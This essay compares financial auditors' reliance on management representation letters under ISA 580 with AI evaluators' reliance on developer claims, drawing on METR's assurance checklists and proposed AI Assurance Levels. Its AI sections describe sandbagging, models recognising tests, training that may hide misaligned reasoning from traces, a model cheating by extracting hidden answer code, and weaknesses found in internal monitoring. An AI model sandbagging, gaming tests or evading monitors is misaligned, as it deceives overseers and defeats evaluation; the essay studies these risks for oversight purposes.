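# Management representation letters in financial auditing as a model for AI evaluators' reliance on developer claims

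## What a representation letter is, and why AI evaluators need something like it

A management representation letter is a signed letter that a company's executives give to its auditor near the end of an audit. They confirm that they have met their responsibility for preparing the accounts, that the accounts include every transaction, and that the auditor has received all the information the company agreed to provide. Most letters also cover many other matters, depending on the business. Each of these statements is called a written representation. Auditors in much of the world follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). ISA 580 is the standard for these letters.

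National bodies issue ISA 580 under their own names with small changes. Paragraphs 3 and 4, which contain the core rule, are the same in the UK Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009) and the New Zealand External Reporting Board's *ISA (NZ) 580 Written Representations* (2011). Written representations are necessary evidence for completing an audit, but they are never sufficient on their own for any matter they cover. Even if management's representations are reliable, the auditor must still gather the same kind and amount of other evidence.

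Suppose an auditor has worked with a finance director for ten years and has never caught her in an error. The auditor still has to check the stock in the warehouse, because an honest finance director can be wrong about what is in it, and the auditor can't tell from her signature on the representation letter whether she is.

### The parties, the opinion and the evidence

Management means the executives who run the company and prepare its accounts. The board (auditing standards use the phrase "those charged with governance") oversees them. The auditor is an outside firm that examines the accounts for shareholders, lenders and other readers who cannot inspect the books themselves. The division of duties between management and the board varies by country. In New Zealand the auditor puts the main requests to the board, since the XRB considers the board generally responsible for the accounts even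 when it has delegated the work.

An audit ends in an opinion on whether a company's financial statements "present fairly, in all material respects" its financial position, results and cash flows under the accounting rules. This is a narrower claim than many readers suppose, because it does not guarantee that every figure is right. The quoted wording appears in a sample representation letter from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards for companies listed in the United States.

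In the same sample letter, an omission or misstatement is material, whatever its size, if it would probably change or influence the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the information. For example, a small payment to a director's brother could be material even though a larger error in the stationery budget would not be. Management and the auditor may agree on a threshold and leave smaller matters out of the letter. The threshold does not apply to statements about anything other than amounts in the accounts, such as the statement that the company has made all its financial records available.

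An auditor needs sufficient appropriate evidence to support the opinion. "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, meaning that it is relevant to the point at issue and comes from a source the auditor can rely on. A larger quantity does not make up for poor quality. For example, fifty invoices from the company's own system may be weaker evidence that a customer owes money than one reply sent directly by the customer to the auditor. The quality of a written representation is inherently limited because it comes from the people whose work the auditor is checking, and a second or third executive's signature does not change that.

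### Why auditors ask for a statement that settles nothing

Auditors insist on the letter, even though it cannot settle any question and saves no other work, largely because the other evidence is not sufficient either. Under the FRC edition, what the auditor has found out about how management carried out its responsibilities is incomplete until management confirms that it believes it has fulfilled them. The standard's example is completeness of information. An auditor who has read a thousand documents has learned nothing about one that was never handed over. Only someone inside the company can state that nothing is missing, so the auditor has to ask.

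In giving that confirmation, management also accepts its responsibilities. At the start of an audit, management agrees to prepare the accounts and give the auditor the access they need. The letter repeats those duties in the same words and adds that management has carried them out. An executive who has signed it will find it hard to argue later that the accounts were the auditor's job or that nobody asked about a missing contract. A knowingly false statement to an auditor can also be a crime.

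Some facts also exist mostly in managers' heads. The PCAOB gives the example of a company that plans to close a line of business. Few documents may prove such a plan, so the auditor obtains a written statement of management's intent. The auditor still assesses that statement, and under ISA 580 may look at whether management has carried out its stated intentions in the past, its reasons for this one, and whether the company is able to do it.

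The letter also serves the more mundane purpose of putting managers' oral answers in writing. Managers answer many questions in meetings and by phone during an audit, and an answer that was right in November may be wrong by February. The letter confirms that those answers still hold and reduces the chance that managers and auditors misunderstood each other.

Signing is also supposed to make people check. According to the FRC text, a request for a written answer may prompt management to think about the matter more rigorously than an oral question would. A chief executive who has to sign a statement about the cost of cleaning up a polluted site may first ask the engineers, or the actuary if the statement is about a pension liability. The auditor can also ask management to confirm in writing that it made the inquiries it thought appropriate, though the standard does not expect a formal new process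 for this. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, warns in its guide to ISA 580 that the statements have value as evidence only if the signatories know the subject. The idea that writing produces more care is plausible, but the IAASB said only that this "may" happen and offered no data.

Finally, if a manager willingly says something in conversation but won't sign her name to it, the auditor has a reason to look harder. Refusing to sign also has consequences for the company. If management withholds the basic representations about the accounts and the information supplied, ISA 580 requires the auditor to issue a disclaimer of opinion, a statement that there was not enough evidence to form one. That is a serious problem for a company that needs audited accounts to borrow or to stay listed. I think this is the main difference between the letter and an ordinary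 questionnaire.

ICAEW's guide lists limiting over-reliance on written representations first among the issues that ISA 580 addresses. Over-reliance is tempting because a signature costs almost nothing compared with a stock count in four countries.

### How the letter became compulsory

In the United States, the accountants' professional body, the AICPA, made the representation letter compulsory in 1977 with its Statement on Auditing Standards No. 19. A replacement applied to periods ending on or after 30 June 1998, and the PCAOB later adopted that text, now AS 2805, for listed companies. The substance has been stable. Under AS 2805, management's representations are part of the evidence but "not a substitute" for the procedures that give an opinion its basis. For other American audits, the AICPA issued a redrafted standard, AU-C 580, for periods ending on or after 15 December 2012, and the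 guide O'Reilly's *AU 333* notes no significant change in the requirements. Britain and Ireland applied the current international text to periods ending on or after 15 December 2010, and New Zealand followed in 2011.

The IAASB is rewriting several of the standards around ISA 580. In June 2026 it approved drafts of ISA 330, ISA 500 and ISA 520, which deal with how auditors respond to risk, judge evidence and use analytical comparisons. The IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) lists comments as open until 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets late 2027 for the final versions. ISA 580 is not among the standards under revision or the knock-on changes summarised in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) by the AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, so the core rule looks set to stay.

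The draft of ISA 500 could still affect how auditors treat a letter. It would require them to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, not just consider them as they do now, and it lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes to look for. Management's statement about its own accounts does poorly on absence of bias almost by definition. If the draft changes anything for representations, it probably pushes auditors further toward the position in paragraph 4.

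### The outside evaluator of an AI model

An outside evaluator is an organisation, independent of the developer, that tests an AI model or assesses the developer's claims about the model's risks. It has a version of the auditor's problem, but with less information. It can give the model tasks and score the results, but it rarely sees how the developer trained the model.

A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may lack the skill, but the same score could have other explanations. The developer may have suppressed the skill in training in a way that a little further training would undo, or its staff may have tools that get much better performance out of the same model. The model may also have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer's staff can rule out some of these explanations using training records and internal tests that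 the evaluator never sees.

Early evaluations had little protection against this. METR, an American research nonprofit that assesses whether frontier models could cause catastrophes, examined GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023 and has insisted that nobody should regard it as having "audited" them. It worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed to use the results in deciding on release. The evaluators could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which had a longer context length and solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that both differences were relevant to the limits the evaluators had observed. A financial auditor who had seen only an earlier draft of the accounts would have no basis for an opinion on the published ones.

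METR had more to work with in August 2025, when it assessed gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5. The work took three weeks, and in some tests METR could read the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the main results. METR estimated that the model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person around 2 hours 15 minutes (confidence interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes). The figure for OpenAI's earlier o3 model was 1 hour 30 minutes. METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead researchers strategically about its abilities, or to be capable of copying itself and operating outside human control.

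Those conclusions depended on the model not having faked its results. An automated monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs. But when METR staff read traces by hand, they found the model sometimes reasoning about being tested, and in one case correctly identifying the exact test environment. METR had not used rigorous countermeasures and accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation. It judged this unlikely because it would have required a sudden jump in ability or a sharp drop in how faithfully the traces reflected the model's reasoning. METR asked OpenAI for assurance that neither had happened.

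METR used an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that it asks a developer to confirm or deny, including assumptions about how the developer trained the model and whether its staff know of contrary evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the checklist as new and says that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the measurements were not misleading. According to the OpenAI system card, the background information gave METR "much higher confidence" than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations.

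An auditor would be uneasy about that sentence. METR also had evidence from its task results and from the traces, but the answers partly filled a gap that more testing might have narrowed. Under ISA 580, a reliable answer from management is no reason to do less testing. In METR's defence, it was not issuing an audit opinion, and it described its conclusions as tentative. It also expected that models closer to dangerous ability would need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including stronger fine-tuning to draw out what a model can do.

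The checklist also lacked most of the formal features of a representation letter. The system card gives summarised examples of the answers, attributes them to OpenAI as a company and names no signatory. Replying to readers' questions about METR's report, Lucas Sato said that METR had withheld the checklist's exact wording and further details, and that the redactions had not affected its conclusions. If OpenAI had declined to answer, METR would have had no standard to follow in deciding what to do next. METR also depends on developers' cooperation for much of its access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, of which twelve were partnerships with the developer and three concerned Chinese models that METR tested without the companies' involvement.

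The practice has continued all the same. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to answer a similar checklist. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received updated answers to a later questionnaire, much as an auditor asks management to update an old letter. METR and each company still decide between themselves what the developer has to answer, who is accountable for the answers and how far the evaluator must check them.

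## Deciding which claims may rest on a representation

Management makes the same few general statements in every audit under ISA 580. Other standards add statements on particular subjects, and the auditor asks for more where the accounts depend on something only management knows. How much the auditor can rely on each statement depends mostly on what other evidence could exist.

### How auditors sort the statements

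The general statements, in paragraphs 10 and 11, cover management's responsibilities and the completeness of the accounts and information. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018), the Irish edition of the standard, explains that if the auditor can't trust these statements, the auditor must disclaim an opinion because the errors could be anywhere in the accounts.

Ten other standards require statements on particular subjects. On fraud, management states that it has told the auditor about any known or suspected fraud by managers, by employees with important control duties, or by anyone else who could materially affect the accounts. It also discloses fraud allegations from employees, former employees, analysts and regulators. If the company chose not to correct errors the auditor found, management states that they are immaterial, both individually and in total, and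 attaches a list of them. It also confirms that the accounts reflect later events where the accounting rules require this, such as the February collapse of a customer who owed money in December.

Auditors can also examine all of these in other ways. They can test for fraud directly and read the bank statements and board minutes for the weeks after the year-end. They usually know about the uncorrected errors because they found them. The signed statement covers whatever those tests missed, and it stops management from claiming later that it never saw the list of errors.

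Management's intentions are harder to verify because there may be almost no other evidence of them. Suppose a company says it will hold a bond until it matures in 2031, so it values the bond using a method that ignores changes in the market price. No bank or supplier can confirm that plan. IAASA accepts that an auditor may be unable to get enough evidence about such an investment without a written statement of management's intentions. The statement is still not enough on its own, and AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 580 Written Representations* (2018) has the same rule in the same words.

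So the auditor looks at the facts around the intention, including whether the company held its earlier bonds to maturity or sold them whenever it ran short of cash, why it wants to keep this one, and whether it can afford to. The auditor also considers whether anything else in the audit contradicts the plan, such as a board paper about raising money. Past conduct is often the best evidence available, because an intention is easy to state and even an honest manager can change her mind later. It is still fairly weak evidence. A company that carried out its last five plans may drop the sixth, and a new company has no record to examine.

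### What METR asked Anthropic to confirm

METR published its assurance checklist in October 2025, in an appendix to its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The checklist has ten assumptions, one of which has four parts. METR was not able to publish Anthropic's answers.

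The table below sorts METR's plain list of items by where an evaluator would have to look for evidence, and its last column suggests what could replace or support the developer's word. The sorting and suggestions are not METR's. In the table, "training records" includes design documents and code. A token is a word or part of a word, a checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training, and reinforcement learning is training by reward.

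| Assumption | Where to look | Evidence to replace or support the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No training silently reduced an ability relevant to Anthropic's risk thresholds for autonomy or AI research | Training records | Training logs and samples of the data; further training to see whether the ability returns |
| 2. No undisclosed innovation substantially changes the model's dangerous abilities (for example, a scratchpad shared by many copies) | Staff knowledge | Interviews with engineers; the setup that staff use internally |
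| 3. The model does not do unusually large amounts of hidden computation between visible tokens | Training records | Design documents and code; tests of what it can solve without writing out its reasoning |
| 4. Nobody knows of a reason why reasoning traces would look misleadingly readable, faithful or innocent | Staff knowledge | Private interviews, plus the evidence for the four parts below |
| 4a. Traces come from pretraining and rewards for outcomes, and nobody summarises or alters them | Training records | Training configuration; raw output from the same runs |
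| 4b. Nobody directly trained the traces to be readable or to win human approval | Training records | The code that calculates rewards |
| 4c. The model received no direct penalty for traces about scheming, deception or similar behaviour | Training records | Reward code and logs, including a search for graders that could see the traces |
| 4d. Traces have not looked less readable or faithful than those of other models | Model interface | The evaluator's own comparison across models |
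| 5. Nobody saw the model sandbag at any point in training, and monitoring should have caught it | Training records | Earlier checkpoints, monitoring logs, and tests of the monitor on planted cases |
| 6. Nobody knows of an unusual reason why test results would mislead | Staff knowledge | Private interviews; internal incident reports |
| 7. METR has all other information essential to judging the upper limit of dangerous autonomous abilities | Staff knowledge | Interviews, whistleblowing channels, and comparison with internal documents |
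| 8. METR's access and information are enough to roughly match the best internal performance | Model interface | A rerun of some of the developer's own tests |
| 9. The model has no known abilities that need tools or settings METR lacks | Staff knowledge | Internal guides to getting the best performance; interviews with heavy users |
| 10. METR's interface returns raw reasoning traces, not summaries | Model interface | Comparison of trace length with the token count; the developer's logs of the same runs |

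An outside evaluator can test a few of these assumptions with access to the model alone, but even those tests may be less conclusive than they seem. The eighth assumption is about elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry, can determine whether an ability appears at all. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound.

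An evaluator can't show through its own tests that it has reached the limit of the model's capabilities. It can rerun some of the developer's internal tests and check whether the scores match, which would leave it much less to take on trust. OpenAI now shares specific elicitation guidance with evaluators and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. That is useful, but the guidance is itself OpenAI's claim about which methods work best.

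METR disputed one of Anthropic's claims about Opus 4's abilities, that the model often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of work. METR thought a very expensive setup, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, might do many hour-long software tasks reliably. Anthropic had published no results from such a setup. METR did not think success on these tasks would show a serious sabotage risk, so resolving the disagreement mattered little.

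Training records matter more for the assumptions about rewards and reasoning traces, because honest staff may not know the answer. A large training process can have many reward signals written by different people, and one may affect the traces by accident. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the traces. When METR asked it to look again, Anthropic found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Having the chief executive sign the first statement would not have prevented that mistake, but searching the reward code might have.

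The mistake mattered because clean traces are supposed to be evidence that a model has no misaligned goals. If training penalises a model for writing about such goals, the model may learn to leave them out of the text without giving them up. METR called this a significant disagreement with Anthropic's argument. It still agreed that the overall risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

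METR was also unconvinced by Anthropic's claim that it would be hard for Opus 4 to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, because Anthropic had made great efforts to train it to perform reliably. Anthropic did not describe this training, and METR pointed out that if it had focused on short tasks, the model could more easily have held back on long ones.

Claims about earlier checkpoints are especially hard for readers to check. A LessWrong post, *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, points out that a developer can't publish the evidence that no checkpoint was scheming to get through its training, because the evidence is too sensitive. That is a good reason to let an evaluator see the evidence in confidence, but not to accept a signed statement in its place.

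Tests of the model can't verify claims about what staff know, such as the claim that nobody at Anthropic has a reason to distrust the results. The seventh assumption, about essential information, closely resembles the completeness statement in ISA 580, and the evaluator has to ask the developer about it for the same reason an auditor has to ask management. Private interviews can turn up a contradiction, but they can't rule out that an employee who wasn't interviewed knows of a problem.

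No item is a statement of intention. This looks like a gap, because METR also agreed that risk was low for other models within the scope of Anthropic's report, including future ones. Whether their risk stays low depends partly on how Anthropic trains them. METR had recommended avoiding unnecessary training pressure on the models' reasoning, and found it promising that Anthropic had suggested steps to do this. An evaluator could treat this plan much as an auditor treats the bond, by asking whether Anthropic has kept similar commitments before and whether the next model's training code reflects the plan.

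The checklist also has no equivalent of management's statement that all transactions are recorded in the accounts. Its items concern only the model under review, so a developer could truthfully confirm all ten while its staff use a more capable model that the evaluator doesn't know about. This gap is acceptable if the evaluator is judging only Opus 4. For a judgement about the company, the developer would also have to state that it has disclosed every major training run and every model in internal use.

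Auditors may ask management to disclose every weakness it knows of in the company's internal controls. Under a formal regime for AI, evaluators could also ask a developer to disclose every way it knows of to get around its monitoring of its own models. The developer would probably have some to disclose. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR reported in March 2026 that the attacks had exposed several new vulnerabilities.

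### The AI Assurance Levels as a scale of reliance

An evaluator can use training records only if the developer gives access to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit supports. The levels also indicate how much an auditor may rely on the company's claims, because the auditor takes less on the company's word at each higher level.

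| Level | What the auditor still takes on trust | What the audit can miss | Rough cost | Feasible, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of the company's statements | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed systems or training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
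| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | That no unknown evasion technique exists and well-studied cryptography holds | Completely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in that cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

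The cost figures are loose estimates, as Brundage and colleagues say themselves. The two later dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

An AAL-1 audit typically lasts from a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor tests several versions through the developer's interface, reads reasoning traces, and can switch some safety filters on and off. The auditor also receives written representations, an organisation chart and statements about training from the company, and interviews a few key people there. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other fields would not call this an audit, and financial auditing is plainly one of them, given paragraph 4 of ISA 580. At this level, most of the training assumptions in METR's checklist rest on the developer's answer.

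At AAL-2 the auditor works for months and bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It sees samples of training logs, part of the training data, records of how the company allocated computing power, and information on past incidents. It reruns some of the company's internal tests and uses statistical signatures to confirm that the model it examined is the one customers get. It also compares staff accounts of how decisions are made with the written policy. At roughly this level, the auditor can check a claim such as "nobody penalised the traces", but it would still miss a penalty in a part of training it did not sample.

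At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any system or decision over several years and has full access to all the models. Compute accounting, a systematic record of where the company's computing power went, should reveal a major undisclosed training run. Someone other than the company has to pay the auditor. Even so, Brundage and colleagues do not think a very sceptical party would rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

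AAL-4 is for a company that may be trying hard to cheat. It involves tamper-evident logs, hardware that can prove what it has run, several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections, and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrow from how arms control treaties are verified and suggest that an agreement between the United States and China might need this level.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Access is cumulative, so an AAL-4 audit still includes the written representations that a company gives at AAL-1. ISA 580 likewise requires auditors to request written representations even when they have better evidence.

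The scale gives each audit a single level, which is a weakness if an evaluator uses it to decide on reliance, because reliance varies from claim to claim. An AAL-1 evaluator can check for itself whether one model's traces look less readable than another's, but with the same access it may have no evidence about the rewards that shaped those traces.

### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

AAL-2 was meant to come first, provided someone invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. Evaluators have since done several parts of it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, one from February to March and one from August to October. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and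 found new vulnerabilities. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR raw reasoning traces and information about incidents inside the company.

However, nobody appears to have published an audit labelled AAL-2. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits at AVERI, his think tank. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) still describes outside evaluations as mostly pre-release tests through external interfaces. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reported in September that there was no standard for a rigorous audit. The forecast was probably about right on feasibility, in that a willing developer could host an AAL-2 audit now. Developers still lack an agreed method for such an audit and a reason to accept one.

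Progress toward AAL-3 has been faster on access to people than on technology. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Charnock and colleagues note that the heads of frontier companies have committed to hosting such assessments. They recommend that developers start now, make the assessments continuous, and have the evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The assessments would cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment.

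This would bring evaluators much closer to staff knowledge, but it would not amount to AAL-3. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though not findings that were merely unfavourable. Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, who called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, similarly worries about auditors who befriend the staff. He also thinks auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. Both of his points seem right, but they conflict, because an evaluator who talks to staff every day will hear more and may find it harder to report damaging findings.

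METR meets AAL-3's condition on payment because it accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, although companies supply access and tokens. The technical conditions are further from being met. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried one system for mutually protected testing, but only on small models outside production. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss ways of proving facts about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. The methods in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) include confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. There is no public sign that any frontier developer has the compute accounting AAL-3 requires. Early 2027 now looks too optimistic for AAL-3,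 and late 2027 looks doubtful for AAL-4.

### A rule for relying on the developer's word

An evaluator should first ask whether its conclusion would change if the statement were false. METR recommended something similar to Anthropic, that its risk report spell out which evidence was critical, meaning evidence whose failure would change the conclusion. The evaluator can simply file a statement that wouldn't affect the conclusion, but if the statement would, the evaluator needs to know whether better evidence exists and whether it can get it.

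A representation may be the main evidence for a conclusion only if no better evidence could reasonably exist, the person making it is in a position to know, and it agrees with whatever related evidence the evaluator can check. Statements of intention can meet these conditions, as can statements that the company knows of nothing else relevant. Even these need supporting evidence under paragraph 4 of ISA 580. A developer's promise not to train against reasoning traces could qualify if the company had kept such promises before and its current training code was consistent with the new one.

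When the evaluator has better evidence, the representation should only supplement it. For example, METR used Anthropic's estimates of effective compute to judge how far Opus 4's abilities could have jumped from those of an earlier model. These estimates express how much more computation went into one model than another, after allowing for better methods. METR could not directly verify them, but it had also measured Opus 4 and 4.1 on its own software tasks, so the estimates were not its only evidence.

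The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because METR's own measurement failed. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the length of task the model could complete half the time at about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

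METR nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is independent of OpenAI, but it is only weak evidence about whether a particular model departs from it. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on the developer's scores, even though an evaluator with access to the model could in principle have rerun some of those benchmarks. Under the rule here, METR should have done so or drawn a narrower conclusion. It did state its uncertainty openly and warn readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

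The evaluator must decline to draw a conclusion that depends on a developer's claim if better evidence exists but the evaluator can't get it. It must also decline while strong evidence against the claim remains unexplained, or if the developer won't confirm that it has shared all the essential information. The evaluator can decline on one question and still answer others. For example, an evaluator with no access to reward code can report what a model did in tests, but it should not conclude from clean reasoning traces that the model has no misaligned goals.

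METR recognised a similar limit in the same evaluation. OpenAI had shared incidents of fairly overt misbehaviour by the model, and METR took some reassurance from OpenAI having caught them. If a later model shows fewer such incidents, it may be better behaved or it may have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell which, and that ordinary testing before release is not enough. Without that access, the evaluator should leave the question open, even if the developer is willing to sign a statement that the model is better behaved.

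## Writing the letter and choosing who signs

The auditor usually drafts the representation letter, and management signs it. In the procedure set out in ICAEW's *Letters of representation* (2012), a helpsheet for members, the audit firm adapts a specimen letter to the company and sends it to the managers, who print it on company letterhead, sign it and return it. This lets the auditor choose what management is asked to confirm, but a busy finance director can sign two pages that someone else wrote without thinking hard about any of it. Both sides need to know what each phrase commits her to and what it lets her avoid committing to.

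### What the usual phrases commit a signatory to

Management addresses the letter to the auditor, so managers can't easily claim later that they meant a statement for someone else. A public statement is a poor substitute, although if the law requires managers to declare publicly that they have met their responsibilities, ISA 580 lets the auditor accept that declaration in place of the matching part of the letter. A bare statement that the company has approved its accounts is not enough, because it doesn't show that management consciously made each representation. An AI evaluator who relies on a sentence in a system card has a similar problem, because the developer wrote it for the public, not to answer the evaluator's question.

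The letter covers every period mentioned in the audit report, including earlier years shown for comparison. A finance director who joined in October has to sign for the whole year, even if she objects that she can't vouch for the spring, because she is now responsible for the accounts as a whole. Otherwise a company could avoid vouching for the earlier months by replacing its finance director just before the year-end. The reliability of her statements about the spring still depends on the inquiries she has made since joining.

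The phrase "to the best of our knowledge and belief" commits signatories only to being honest, so a finance director who is sincerely mistaken about the stock has not lied. Auditors may accept the phrase from people with the right responsibilities and knowledge. In the FRC edition, it does not force the auditor to disclaim an opinion as long as the audit found no evidence that the statements are incorrect. But when an auditor asks managers to reconfirm that they understand and accept their responsibilities, the managers have to do so without the phrase.

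The phrase gives signatories little reason to find out more, and the usual statement that they have made inquiries only partly fixes this. They must have asked somebody, but they decide how much asking was enough. ICAEW's *Management Representation Letters* (2002) suggests firmer wording, in which the directors confirm that they questioned staff with relevant knowledge and, where appropriate, inspected documents, sufficiently to be able to properly make each statement. ICAEW also advises auditors to ask the signatories what steps they took. That question is probably more useful than the wording, because the answer should include names and files that the auditor can follow up.

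The same guidance describes a 2002 High Court case about a possibly ill-informed signatory. Barings Futures (Singapore), the subsidiary where Nick Leeson ran up the losses that ruined Barings Bank, had sued its auditor, Deloitte & Touche. Deloitte argued that a director had signed representation letters recklessly. It failed to prove that he knew the statements were untrue, had no honest belief in them, or didn't care whether they were true. The judge added that if Deloitte had proved recklessness, the company would have been liable for the director's conduct and Deloitte would have had a complete defence. An auditor who accepts a letter from an honest director who knows little therefore gets weak evidence and may get no legal protection.

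A materiality threshold lets the signatories leave out trivial errors. Without one, no honest executive of a large company could state that the accounts include every transaction. The PCAOB's *AU Section 333 Management Representations*, the predecessor of AS 2805, allows the threshold to differ from one statement to another. The threshold doesn't apply to fraud by managers or by employees with important control duties, because a manager who steals $500 may also have lied about much larger things.

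The sample letter's completeness clause limits its promise of full information to that "of which we are aware", which protects a signatory from whatever her staff never told her. An honest signatory may also need to write in an exception. ISA 580 gives the example of a company that has supplied everything except records destroyed in a fire, in which case the auditor has to consider how the missing records affect the opinion. The PCAOB text similarly shows how to disclose an allegation of fraud by citing the minutes of a particular board meeting, and an exception like that is much more useful to an auditor than a clause without one.

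The date of the letter must be as near as practicable to the date of the audit report, but not after it. The auditor needs the letter as evidence, so the report can't come first. The letter has to be recent because an executive who signs in early February can't account for a lawsuit that arrives in March. If the auditor obtained a statement on a specific point partway through the audit, it may need updating at the end.

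American auditors sometimes obtain a separate updating letter, for example when a company's former auditor reissues an old report. In it, management states whether it has learned anything that would change its earlier representations, and whether later events require an adjustment or disclosure in the accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment* kept the requirement for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2017.

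### Responsibility, knowledge and sub-certification

ISA 580 calls for signatories who are both responsible for the accounts and knowledgeable about the matters in the letter. These may be different people, such as a board chair who has authority over the accounts and a warehouse manager who knows exactly what stock exists. As a compromise, the chief executive and chief finance officer usually sign. New Zealand's sample letter has signature lines for two directors, and the FRC edition recommends that the board, not management, give any representation that is critical to the audit evidence.

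The auditor decides who is best placed to sign, and may want separate statements from other people on narrow points. The PCAOB text mentions the person who keeps the minutes, who can confirm that they are complete, and the managers of a parent company, who can state whether they intend to keep funding a subsidiary.

No chief executive of a company with 40,000 employees knows most of what is in the letter first-hand. The PCAOB text allows signatories to be knowledgeable "directly or through others in the organization", and sub-certification documents this reliance on others. The controller of each division signs a statement about that division's books, regional finance heads sign relying on those statements, and the finance officer signs the representation letter relying on theirs. Executives can use the same chain to support the certifications that US law requires of them. Sub-certification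 puts each question to someone who might be able to answer it, and it can bring bad news to senior executives before the letter goes out.

However, if everyone in the chain relies on the person below, nobody may have checked the books. Suppose a divisional controller copies last year's form without checking anything. The regional head sees a signed form, the finance officer sees a full set of them, and both can honestly say they made inquiries. The auditor then receives a letter that seems to be backed by forty people, but its statement about that division depends on the controller's unchecked form.

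Thresholds make this worse. If 30 divisions each leave out errors below $1 million, each could omit $900,000 and the group accounts could be wrong by $27 million without anyone breaking the rules of the form. Qualifiers also accumulate, so the finance officer's statement may amount to her belief about what a regional head believes about a controller's belief.

ICAEW offers a partial remedy for subjects the directors don't deal with closely, such as complex financial instruments. The manager responsible writes a specialist memorandum to the board, and the directors attach it to their own letter and refer to it there. The directors keep overall responsibility, and the auditor learns whom to question. An auditor could go further and ask to see the work behind a few of the sub-certificates.

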